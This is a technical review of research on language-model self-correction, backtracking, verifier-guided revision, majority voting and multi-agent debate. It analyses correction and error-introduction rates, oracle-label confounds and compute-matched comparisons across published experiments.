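# Backtracking, self-refinement and verifier-guided revision in language models: what the evidence shows about reasoning robustness

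## What do revision, backtracking and verification mean, and how is their benefit measured?

Large language models usually write out their working before answering problems that take several steps. This working, called the *chain of thought*, often contains mistakes. Researchers have tried several remedies, including asking the model to review and change its answer, training it to abandon a bad line of reasoning partway, and adding a checker that sends faulty work back. The published results conflict. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the early literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found some reports of clear gains and others that models could neither fix nor detect their errors. They attributed much of the conflict to loosely defined questions and unfair comparisons, so both the terms and the way benefits are measured need precise definitions.

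### How an early mistake reaches the answer

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far. The software picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole output y of T tokens, for a question x, is therefore a product:

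p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1}, x)

Each token a model generates becomes part of the input for all later tokens. Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pencils and gives away 15 pencils. To find how many are left, the model first writes "12 × 8 = 86". Even if it makes no further mistakes, it will calculate 86 − 15 = 71 instead of the correct answer, 81.

A language model usually cannot delete an early error, but it can correct the error in later text. It can write "wait, 12 × 8 is 96" and continue from 96. The wrong line stays in the text, but nothing forces later steps to use it. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the model itself cannot roll back an early error, which is true of the tokens but too strong a claim about the reasoning. Writing token by token doesn't rule out looking ahead, either. Anthropic, which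 makes the Claude models, traced Claude's internal activity while it wrote verse and found that it chose possible rhymes before starting the line. Some experimental models can also delete text. *Reviser* (2026) describes models whose actions include erasing what they have written, and the versions trained for self-correction did so in more than nine out of ten outputs.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts with the simplest case of errors over a long chain, in which every step succeeds with the same probability p and nothing gets corrected. The chance of t correct steps in a row is then p^t. At 99% accuracy per step, that chance falls below 50% at step 69 and is about 37% at step 100. At 99.9%, it stays above 50% until step 693.

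They then tested whether the per-step rate stays constant. On each turn, the models looked up a word in a supplied list and added its number to a running total. The experimenters replaced the earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong ones. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated properly from the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of planted errors rose, including in larger models. A wrong step can therefore do harm both because later steps compute from it and because its presence makes new mistakes more likely. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, run in "thinking" mode, did not show the effect, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. If so, they were ignoring the errors rather than repairing them.

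### Three responses to a mistake

*Revision* here means any second pass in which a model may change an answer it has already given. The simplest way to do this is to let the model finish and then ask again. Kamoi and colleagues divide the usual procedure into an initial response, feedback on it, and a refined response, though some methods skip the feedback and ask directly for a better answer. In *self-refinement*, one model drafts an answer, criticises it and rewrites it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that the misconception behind the draft may also shape the criticism, in which case the rewrite repeats the same error with better wording.

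*Backtracking* means abandoning the current line of reasoning and resuming from an earlier step. It can happen long before the model has an answer to revise. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) defines it as the ability both to stop a chain of reasoning before it is complete and to return, within the text, to an earlier state. One way to train this is to show the model a wrong step, then a special marker meaning "go back", then the right step, with the wrong step remaining visible throughout.

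An outside program can also do the backtracking, and it deletes the abandoned text. In tree search, a controller keeps several partial solutions, scores them and drops the poor ones. Wang and colleagues' system splits the reasoning into segments, measures how uncertain the model was while writing each one, and erases and regenerates any segment whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Segments that are wrong but written with low uncertainty pass this check.

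The remaining option is to revise using a *verifier's* report. A verifier is anything that judges an answer or a step, such as a set of software tests, a proof checker or another language model. An *exact checker* is a verifier that applies fixed formal rules. Cai and colleagues give the basic loop, in which the process returns to an earlier state and tries again when a step scores below some threshold. A failed test gives the model new information about its answer, which merely asking "Are you sure?" usually doesn't do.

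*Intrinsic self-correction* is revision in which the model gets no outside information about whether it was right. Some experiments that look intrinsic are not, because they use the known correct answer, called an *oracle label*, to decide whether the model keeps revising. Kamoi and colleagues class these designs as unrealistic, since anyone who already has the answer doesn't need the model to revise. They also ask whether the first answer was as good as the available tools allowed. If a method searches the web only while revising, part of its gain may come from the search.

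In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from educational psychology between the ability to detect an error and the ability to produce something better. This distinction applies to all of these methods. A verifier detects errors and leaves the repair to the model, whereas intrinsic self-correction requires the model to do both.

### Four outcomes and one formula

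Researchers can measure the benefit of revision by scoring a model on questions with known answers before and after it revises. Each question then has one of four outcomes: the model is right both times, wrong both times, wrong and then right, or right and then wrong.

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | right to right (kept) | right to wrong (spoiled) |
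| **Wrong before** | wrong to right (repaired) | wrong to wrong (still wrong) |

Let A be the accuracy of the first answers. The *correction rate* c is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the *error introduction rate* e is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. After revision, the right answers come from two places. A fraction A of the questions started right, and 1 − e of those survive. A fraction 1 − A started wrong, and revision repairs c of those. So:

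new accuracy = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)c

Subtracting A leaves a change of (1 − A)c − Ae. Revision helps only if this is positive, which means (for any e above zero)

c/e > A/(1 − A)

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) was an early study to separate the four cases. It calls keeping right answers "confidence" and fixing wrong ones "critique", and found that prompts that improve one tend to worsen the other. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng use the inequality as a stopping rule, under which the model revises again only while the inequality holds. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition and points out that the formula behind it is an identity. It holds exactly for any sample in which the four cases have been counted, but it does not explain why answers change.

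Suppose that revision repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 3% of right ones. A model that starts at an accuracy of 0.50 improves to 0.50 × 0.97 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.585. With the same rates, a model that starts at 0.90 falls slightly, to 0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.893. The ratio c/e is about 6.7 in both cases, but it must exceed 1 for revision to help the first model and 9 for it to help the second.

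| First accuracy A | c/e needed to break even | New accuracy with c = 0.20, e = 0.03 | Largest e that c = 0.20 can offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.585 | 0.200 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.778 | 0.067 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.893 | 0.022 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.932 | 0.011 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.962 | 0.002 |

Repeating the revision does not solve this problem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, model many rounds by feeding each new accuracy back into the formula. If the rates stay fixed, accuracy approaches c/(c + e), here about 0.87, whatever its starting value. The model at 0.50 rises to that level over several rounds, and the model at 0.90 falls to it. Fixed rates are a strong assumption, though, because the answers still wrong after two rounds are presumably harder to correct.

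The main danger for strong models is that revision will spoil right answers, because they have so many of them. At an accuracy of 0.95, even a reviser that fixed every mistake would lower accuracy if it spoiled more than one right answer in 19. The remaining errors may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a small study of older models, classed 62% of GPT-3.5's errors as calculation slips, against 22% for the stronger DeepSeek, which more often set up the problem wrongly. If that pattern is general, c falls as models get stronger, while the required ratio rises. Strong models may still gain from revision, because they may also be better at leaving right answers alone. A also depends on the test, so on a harder one the same model has a lower A and needs a lower ratio to benefit.

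The rates also vary with the setup. Reitich had Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, solve 500 arithmetic problems again after giving it a worked solution to each from another model, Mistral. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers, nearly 40%, but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 0.838 to 0.674. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of its answers and spoiled 10, and its accuracy rose from 0.346 to 0.852. A correction rate therefore describes a procedure used with particular inputs on a particular set of problems, not a trait of the model.

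Many papers report only the accuracy before and after revision, which doesn't show how many wrong answers the model corrected and how many right answers it spoiled. In a well-known early experiment that Reitich reanalyses, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after reconsidering. It could have corrected none of its 9 errors and spoiled 8 right answers, or corrected all 9 and spoiled 17. In the version with an oracle label, the score rose to 195. It could not have fallen, because the procedure left right answers unchanged, making e zero by design.

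### What a gain has to beat

A model that ignores its first answer and solves the problem again will change some of its answers, because the software picks tokens partly at random. If the model has a 90% chance of being right on every question, this "revision" corrects 90% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. The ratio of these two rates is 9, which is exactly break-even, so accuracy stays at 0.90 on average. Average accuracy also stays the same when some questions are easier than others. On a question that the model gets right with probability q, the probability of going from right to wrong, q(1 − q), equals the probability of going from wrong to right, (1 − q)q.

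A high correction rate alone therefore doesn't show that a model detected its errors, because it might have corrected as many by simply answering again. Tao and colleagues compared the two, and on multiple-choice mathematics, none of their five main models did significantly better by revising than by answering afresh.

Even a real gain in accuracy from revision needs to be compared with the gain from *self-consistency*, a simpler method that samples several independent answers and returns the most frequent one. Kamoi and colleagues treat self-consistency as a baseline for self-correction, not a form of it, because it doesn't criticise or rewrite any answer. It works when the right answer recurs more often than any single mistake. Cai and colleagues stress that it fails when the samples share an error.

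A fair comparison between revision and independent sampling requires *matched compute*, meaning that each method may use the same number of answers, tokens or operations. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes using compute in parallel, on many separate attempts, from using it sequentially, to build up one attempt. One round of self-refinement takes three calls to the model, for the draft, the criticism and the rewrite, so it should be compared with a vote among three answers rather than with the first draft alone. Even with the same number of calls, the two methods may use different numbers of tokens, because the rewriting call has to read the draft and the criticism before it writes anything.

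### Four meanings of robustness

Papers on these methods often claim "more robust" reasoning, a phrase with at least four different meanings. Often it means only higher accuracy, which voting can achieve without detecting any mistakes.

It can also mean recovery from an error. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of model agents, defines self-recovery as resolving an error through one's own later reasoning and actions, without outside help. It records separately when the error begins, when the agent recognises it and when the agent recovers. In one example, a web agent clicks the address bar instead of the departure field at step 3, types an airport code there at step 4, recognises the problem at step 5 and reopens the airline's site only at step 8. In controlled tests of recovery, experimenters plant the error themselves so they know exactly where it is.

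A third meaning is keeping a correct answer when someone wrongly objects to it. In the formula, this is the error introduction rate under such objections. It can conflict with recovery, because a model that never changed its answers would score perfectly on this measure but would never correct an error.

Lastly, robustness may mean that a right answer comes from sound reasoning, which the four cells cannot measure. In the pencil example, a model that writes 12 × 8 = 86 and then 86 − 15 = 81 has made two mistakes that cancel, but the scorer still marks its answer right. Training can also overlook bad reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning on outcomes alone rewards a correct output however the model reached it.

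## Can a model improve an answer by rereading it without outside help?

Early hopes for rereading rested on self-refinement, which Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, introduced as a loop that needs no extra training and no outside information. It has four steps:

1. The model reads the task and a few worked examples, then writes a first draft.
2. The same model reads the task and its draft under a second prompt, and writes feedback. The examples in this prompt show criticism that points to a particular phrase and proposes a concrete change.
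3. A stopping rule ends the loop after a fixed number of rounds (at most four in the experiments), or earlier if the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score.
4. If the loop continues, the model reads the task together with all earlier drafts and feedback, writes a new draft and returns to step 2.

In one example, the model writes code that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. It then criticises the code as slow, suggests the formula N(N + 1)/2 and rewrites the code to use it.

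Madaan and colleagues tried the loop on seven tasks with three then-current OpenAI models. With GPT-4, the share of programs that the model sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%, and the share of required concepts that it worked into a text rose from 15% to 45%. The dialogue scores, 25.4 before and 74.6 after, apparently measure preference. The two scores add up to 100 for all three models, which suggests that they are the shares of head-to-head comparisons that each version won.

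Having models critique and revise their own answers barely improved their accuracy in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-4 rose from 92.9% to 93.1%, another model gained 0.2 points, and a third did not improve. The gains were small because the feedback step missed most of the errors. ChatGPT wrote that everything looked good for 94% of the problems, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain rose above 5 points.

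### What happened without the answer key

Other early papers reported large gains on reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced several of these gains to oracle labels, which are the known correct answers. They had models answer, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the loop stopped as soon as the answer matched the label. In the other, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer without the label.

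| Accuracy (%) | First answer | With oracle labels | One round without | Two rounds without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

An oracle label protects right answers and also gives the model extra attempts at the wrong ones. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test with five options per question. Random guessing among the options not yet rejected would correct a quarter of the wrong answers in the first round and a third of the rest in the second, or half in total. That would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8 to 87.9 without any reasoning. The model itself reached 89.7 with the oracle label.

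Reflexion, a 2023 method by Noah Shinn and colleagues, had the same weakness in its reasoning experiments. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short lesson for itself, keeps it in memory and tries again. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, Reflexion detected failures by comparing answers with the correct labels. Huang and colleagues used the same 100 questions and found that GPT-4 gained 10 points with the labels and lost 6 without them. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, later ran Reflexion on several models with and without outside tools. On GSM8K, the average score fell by 18.8 points without tools and rose by 3.4 with them.

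The wording of the review prompt explains part of the damage. The GSM8K prompt for GPT-3.5 included the instruction "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues tried milder wordings on two other models. When they asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, its GSM8K score fell from 91.5 to 91.0, a loss of one question in 200. Llama 2 fell from 62.0 to 58.0 after one round with the same prompt, and to 43.5 with a prompt containing the words "serious problems". No wording produced a gain on either test.

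### Weak first prompts

Huang and colleagues found a second fault in one of the Self-Refine tasks, CommonGen-Hard, in which a model must write a text that uses all of 20 to 30 given concepts. The original first prompt did not clearly require all of them, but the feedback prompt asked the model to look for missing concepts. The revised text therefore benefited from a clearer instruction than the first draft had.

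Madaan and colleagues reported that revision raised concept coverage from 44.0% to 67.0%. Using the original prompts with a newer version of the same model, Huang and colleagues found a rise from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they told the model at the start to include all the concepts, the first draft reached 81.8%. Running the revision loop on that draft lowered coverage to 75.1% and used seven calls to the model instead of one.

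In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) found that revision raised the GSM8K score of Llama 3.1 8B from 17.4% to 43.0%, the largest gain on that test among 28 models. But Tie and colleagues measured the same model at 81.6% on a sample of GSM8K before any revision, nearly twice Zhang's revised score. Most of the gain in Zhang's experiment therefore probably came from repairing a first pass that had failed for reasons such as a short output limit or an unsuitable prompt format.

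### Gains where the model can check its answer

By 2024, Kamoi and colleagues had found no published success with prompted feedback except on tasks with special properties, such as those whose answers split into parts that can be checked separately. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on five newer models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*

Their clearest case is SAT. The model receives a formula made of clauses, such as "x1 or not x6", and must set each variable to true or false so that every clause has at least one true part. Finding a suitable assignment can take a long search, but checking one takes a single pass through the clauses. At the other extreme, they used 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge and reasoning.

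Stav and colleagues give each kind of change as a share of all questions, which makes the damage on HLE look small, at 6% to 9%. Dividing by the number of answers that started right or wrong gives the correction rate c and the error introduction rate e:

| Model | SAT accuracy (%) | SAT c | SAT e | HLE accuracy (%) | HLE c | HLE e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 50% | 6% | 9.5 → 12.5 | 10% | 63% |
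| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 74% | 0% | 11.0 → 13.5 | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 68% | 0.5% | 13.5 → 20.0 | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 58% | 0.7% | 16.5 → 23.5 | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (3 on SAT, 2.5 on HLE) | 97.0 → 100 | 100% | 0% | 34.2 → 35.4 | 16% | 27% |

On SAT, the models corrected at least half of their wrong assignments and almost never spoiled a right one, as expected if they could detect their errors. On HLE, four of the five models overturned more than half of their right answers. Their scores still rose because they had few right answers to lose. Only two of the five HLE gains were statistically significant, and the four weaker models started at 9.5% to 16.5%, a range that blind guessing might reach. The HLE result is better evidence that a second attempt does little harm when few first answers are right than that models can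 find their mistakes.

Stav and colleagues also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of 23 reasoning tasks. All five models gained between 1.4 and 11.7 points on questions that need a short written answer. On multiple-choice questions, three gained and two lost slightly. They then asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to score each task on how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it needs. The average gain from revision had a rank correlation of 0.65 with verifiability and 0.54 with reasoning, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation with verifiability varied by model. It was 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro.

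Some of the gain on BBEH may also come simply from letting the model reason. The first prompt called the model a "precise short-answer engine" and asked only for an answer in a fixed format, while the revision prompt allowed it to think step by step. The results on individual tasks fit this explanation fairly well. Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives where from a list of clues, gained the most, at 16.2 points. They scored 97 out of 100 for reasoning but only 36 for verifiability. Matching brackets, which the judges considered easiest to verify, gained 3.1 points. The explanation doesn't apply to HLE, where the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning from the start and the gains were mostly small.

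The SAT comparison has a milder version of the same problem, because only the revision prompt included an instruction to check the clauses one by one. Stav and colleagues also used greedy decoding throughout, so the model always picked its most probable next token. They compared revision only with a single first answer, not with a vote over several, although Huang and colleagues had already found that a vote beat a debate between copies of a model when both used the same number of answers.

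### How often rereading does harm

Liu and Meng measured both rates for seven models on two mathematics tests and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. Repeated revision raised the accuracy of o3-mini by 3.4 points and that of Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.6, and left that of o4-mini unchanged. The other four models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. These were the models with error introduction rates above about 0.5%. Since the break-even point differs from model to model, the 0.5% figure describes only these models and tests.

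Liu and Meng then changed the prompt to make the model verify its answer before changing it. GPT-4o-mini's error introduction rate fell from 2% to zero, and a 6.2-point loss became a 0.2-point gain. One round at a 2% rate cannot produce a 6.2-point loss, so the loss presumably built up over several rounds. This result is good evidence that unnecessary changes caused the harm. The small gain also shows that the model corrected few of its wrong answers.

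In Zhang's survey of 29 open models, how often revision lowered accuracy depended on the task. It did so in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K and in 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. On BoolQ, Zhang also gave 11 models five different instructions, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it the least.

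CorrectBench, a test collection built by Tie and colleagues, seems to offer weaker support for revision than its average gains imply. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine improved scores on all six datasets where they ran it, including a rise from 18.6% to 40.7% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. But GPQA questions normally come with four options, so guessing would score 25%, and a starting score below that suggests something was wrong with the first pass. On GSM8K, Self-Refine gained 5.3 points, while asking the model to reason step by step gained 5.5.

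Tie and colleagues also measured the two rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Chain-of-Verification, a method in which the model writes and answers checking questions about its own draft. They concluded that the method corrects many errors with little misjudgment. Putting their rates and the model's first accuracy into the formula gives a less cheerful result:

| Dataset | First accuracy | c | e | Implied change |
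|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 32.3% | 31.6% | 8.1% | +18.8 points |
| AQUA (algebra) | 81.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | +0.2 points |
| HotpotQA | 88.3% | 52.1% | 6.7% | +0.2 points |

On HotpotQA, a method that repaired half of all errors would have left accuracy almost where it was.

More rounds of revision don't reliably improve answers. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that early changes to free-form answers were often corrections, while harmful changes dominated later rounds. Multiple-choice answers mostly stayed the same, whether right or wrong. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that revision fixed more answers than it broke overall, but models became less and less able to recognise the right answers still in the loop. This may be partly a selection effect, because right answers that a model easily recognises leave the loop early,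 and the ones that remain are those it tends to doubt.

### Are the mistakes of strong models harder to fix?

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* proposes an *error depth hypothesis*, in which strong models' mistakes come more often from misunderstanding the problem than from faulty arithmetic, so rereading the answer is less likely to catch them.

Direct evidence is limited. On 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, DeepSeek corrected 5 of its 30 errors (17%), GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of 168 (27%) and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 43 of 148 (29%). DeepSeek, the strongest model, made only 30 errors, so the uncertainty ranges overlap. The models themselves also classified the errors as calculation or setup mistakes.

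The counts from Stav and colleagues provide another test of the hypothesis, with mixed results. Gemini 3 Pro was by far the strongest of their five models on BBEH. On the short-answer questions it repaired 9% of its errors, the lowest share of the five, as the hypothesis predicts. But it repaired 25% on the multiple-choice questions, the second highest share, and all of its errors on SAT. A strong model's remaining mistakes can be easy to fix if the task offers a good way to check them. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, whose remaining errors may differ.

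### Is judging easier than generating?

The usual argument for rereading is that judging an answer is easier than producing one, so a model can recognise mistakes it could not avoid. Judging is plainly easier for SAT. One of Stav and colleagues' formulas has 19 variables and 40 clauses, which gives 524,288 possible assignments, but checking one assignment takes at most 40 short steps.

The argument is much weaker for a word problem. The obvious way to check a calculation is to redo it, which is about as hard as doing it the first time and open to the same misreading. For a question of fact, a model that lacks the fact can neither answer nor check. Easy checking isn't enough either. On CommonGen-Hard, revision made a good first draft worse, even though it is easy to see whether a text contains a given word.

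A model's ability to detect errors can also differ from its ability to correct them. In the experiment behind the error depth hypothesis, GPT-3.5 identified 82% of its wrong solutions but corrected only 27%. Claude 3 Haiku identified 10% and corrected 29%, so it must have corrected many answers by solving the problem afresh, without detecting an error. The test used only wrong solutions, though, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100% for detection.

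In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) that did not have to detect their own errors. They showed each model its wrong solution together with the correct answer, and asked for a hint that did not reveal the answer. The same model then tried the question again with its hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, and longer hints went with smaller gains. Knowing that their answer was wrong and what the right one was did not lead these models to a useful explanation, though the result may not carry over to large models.

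Open-ended tasks combine both difficulties. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new trick questions of a type used in psychology. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy a published question. Three of the eight models judged the results. Each model was then told which of its questions had failed, explained why and tried again. The average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but this figure could not fall, because the procedure kept every question that had passed. Of 120 failures that the researchers had sorted by type, 97 were followed by another failure of the same type. For example, a model could explain that it had copied a known puzzle and then copy another one. Models marketed for their reasoning did no better than the rest.

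Models sometimes miss errors for reasons unrelated to difficulty. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) took tasks on which models had missed an error in their own reasoning and presented the same claim as if it came from someone else. The models then flagged the error more often, and changing the apparent source worked better than telling them to distrust themselves. This suggests that a model can sometimes recognise an error but let it pass because the text is its own. The experiment used about 30 tasks per setting, all chosen because the model had failed at first, so it shows that the effect exists but not how common it is.

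Rereading is therefore most promising when the question states the conditions a right answer must meet, and when checking them is a different task from finding the answer. The model must also be able to fix the errors it finds, and the prompt must let it keep an answer that passes the check. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of repeated program repair with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, likewise found that whether models recovered depended overwhelmingly on the task.

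A prompt can sometimes add a different check when the task doesn't offer one. *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Minimal Effort* describes a method that hides one number in the question, adds the model's answer and has the model work out the hidden number. The shop with 12 boxes of 8 pencils that gives away 15 has 81 left. If the model answers 71, the prompt then has it work out how many pencils each box held. The result is 86/12, or about 7.2, which doesn't match the 8 in the question and so exposes the mistake. The right answer gives 8. But if the model overlooks the 15 pencils both times, it will answer 96, calculate 96/12 = 8 and accept the wrong answer.

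## Does revision gain more than a vote over several answers?

Most experiments on rereading compare the revised answer with a single first answer. But a model that revises makes at least two attempts at the question, and extra attempts can raise accuracy even if nothing checks them for mistakes. Self-consistency, which takes a vote over independent answers, gives a rough measure of that gain.

### How a vote helps without finding any errors

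Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each sample has a 0.6 chance of being right, independently of the others. A majority of three is right if all three samples are right or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

With five samples, the chance that the majority is right rises to 68.3%. Voting involves no check of the reasoning, yet it would seem to correct errors if an experimenter scored the result as a revision of the first sample. With three samples, the other two outvote a wrong first answer with probability 0.6² = 0.36 and a right one with probability 0.4² = 0.16. The ratio of this correction rate to the error introduction rate is 2.25, above the 1.5 needed to break even at a starting accuracy of 0.6.

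Voting lowers accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong. If each sample has a 0.4 chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of five 31.7%. Voting would not change the expected score on a test split evenly between questions with a 0.4 chance and questions with a 0.6 chance, because the losses and gains cancel.

Voting works much better when there are many possible wrong answers, as in most mathematics problems. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and no two wrong samples ever agree. Two right samples are then enough to win. With random tie-breaking, the vote is right 49.6% of the time with three samples, 71.5% with five and 93.6% with nine. More generally, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that, with enough samples, the vote is almost certain to be right as long as the right answer is the single most probable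 one, even if its probability is far below half. Their guarantee needs more than K/Δ² samples, where K is the number of possible answers and Δ is the right answer's lead in probability over the most common wrong one. With four options and a 10-point lead, that means more than 400 samples, although fewer will often do.

Voting can correct random errors, but not errors that most samples share. Suppose a model always solves 60% of the questions and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others. One sample scores 60%, and so does a vote among a thousand samples. In the pencil example, if most samples leave out the 15 pencils that the shop gave away, the vote returns 96. Revision could in principle do better here, since the model has to detect the error only once.

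### Debate between copies of a model

Yilun Du and colleagues proposed multi-agent debate in 2023. Several copies of a language model answer the question separately. Each copy then reads the others' answers and reasoning and may change its own answer. After one or more rounds, the method takes the most frequent answer. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the full GSM8K test with three copies of GPT-3.5, which scored 76.7% with a single answer.

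| Answers generated | Vote (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5 | – |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 (one round) |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 (two rounds) |

Du and colleagues compared debate with a vote among three answers, and debate scored slightly higher. When both methods use nine answers, debate scores 5.2 points lower. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate is a way of reaching agreement among several samples, in which the models weigh the answers rather than count them. On this reading, debate improves on a single answer because of the extra samples, not the criticism.

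Choi and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. They model each agent's belief as something like a bag of balls. Suppose 6 of an agent's 10 balls represent the right answer, so it answers correctly with probability 0.6. It then reads five answers from agents with the same belief and adds a matching ball for each. On average three of the five are right, so its expected belief becomes (6 + 3)/(10 + 5), which is still 0.6. This makes the belief a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Any one debate may move agents towards the right answer or away from it, but in this model debate doesn't change their average probability of answering correctly.

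The argument's weak point is that the agents in this model only count answers. They give a sound argument the same weight as a bad one, so the model leaves out the ability to judge arguments, which debate is supposed to use. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the result alongside a competing analysis, in which a response that strongly fits the correct solution raises the group's expected accuracy. Which model is more accurate depends on whether real agents can recognise a good argument, and the proofs don't show whether they can.

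The measurements mostly favour the vote. Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of five debating agents barely changed from round to round. Across seven tests, a vote among the agents' first answers averaged 76.9% with Qwen2.5 7B and 72.4% with Llama 3.1 8B, while the best form of debate averaged 73.8% and 69.9%. Much of that lead comes from arithmetic and GSM8K. On the other five tests, two rounds of debate scored about a point higher than the vote for Qwen and about a point lower for Llama. When an oracle label stopped agents from abandoning right answers, Qwen's score on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50.0% to 68.3%, so the loss of right answers was a large part of what held debate back.

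*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), the broadest test so far, evaluated 23 open models on arithmetic, word problems and two multiple-choice tests. Three agents debating for three rounds averaged 84.4%, compared with 84.8% for a vote among nine samples and 80.4% for a single answer. Debate repaired some errors, with agents going from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%, but a vote over the same number of answers was at least as accurate. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. Teams of different models scored about a point below votes among the same models.

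Some studies are exceptions and found debate slightly ahead of a vote. On inferring product attributes that a listing implies but does not state, *MADIAVE* (2025) reports 87.9% for debate and 86.7% for a vote, at ten calls each. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found a slight average advantage for debate, with many wins and losses cancelling out. A small advantage on some tasks is therefore plausible, though a debate uses more tokens than its number of answers suggests. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, it used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote because every agent has to read the others' work.

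### Sequential attempts against parallel ones

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, report the opposite result for a single model that keeps working on its own answer. They tested five open models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions. In the parallel condition, the model wrote three, six or nine separate chains of thought of up to 4,096 tokens each. The sequential condition used the same number and length limit, but each chain after the first began with the earlier reasoning and an instruction to look for gaps or errors. The sequential method won 43 of 45 comparisons, tied one and lost one. The largest difference was for Qwen3-235B on AIME 2025, which scored 76.7% with the sequential method and 30.0% with the parallel one.

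They also weighted each chain's vote by the model's confidence, measured by the entropy of its next-token probabilities, H = −Σ p log₂ p. Entropy rises as the probabilities spread out. It is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and 1 if the probability is split evenly between two tokens. Each vote has a weight of 1/H, where H is the chain's average entropy, so confident chains count for more even when they are wrong. For example, one chain with an entropy of 0.2 gets a weight of 5 and outvotes two chains with entropies of 0.5, which get 2 each.

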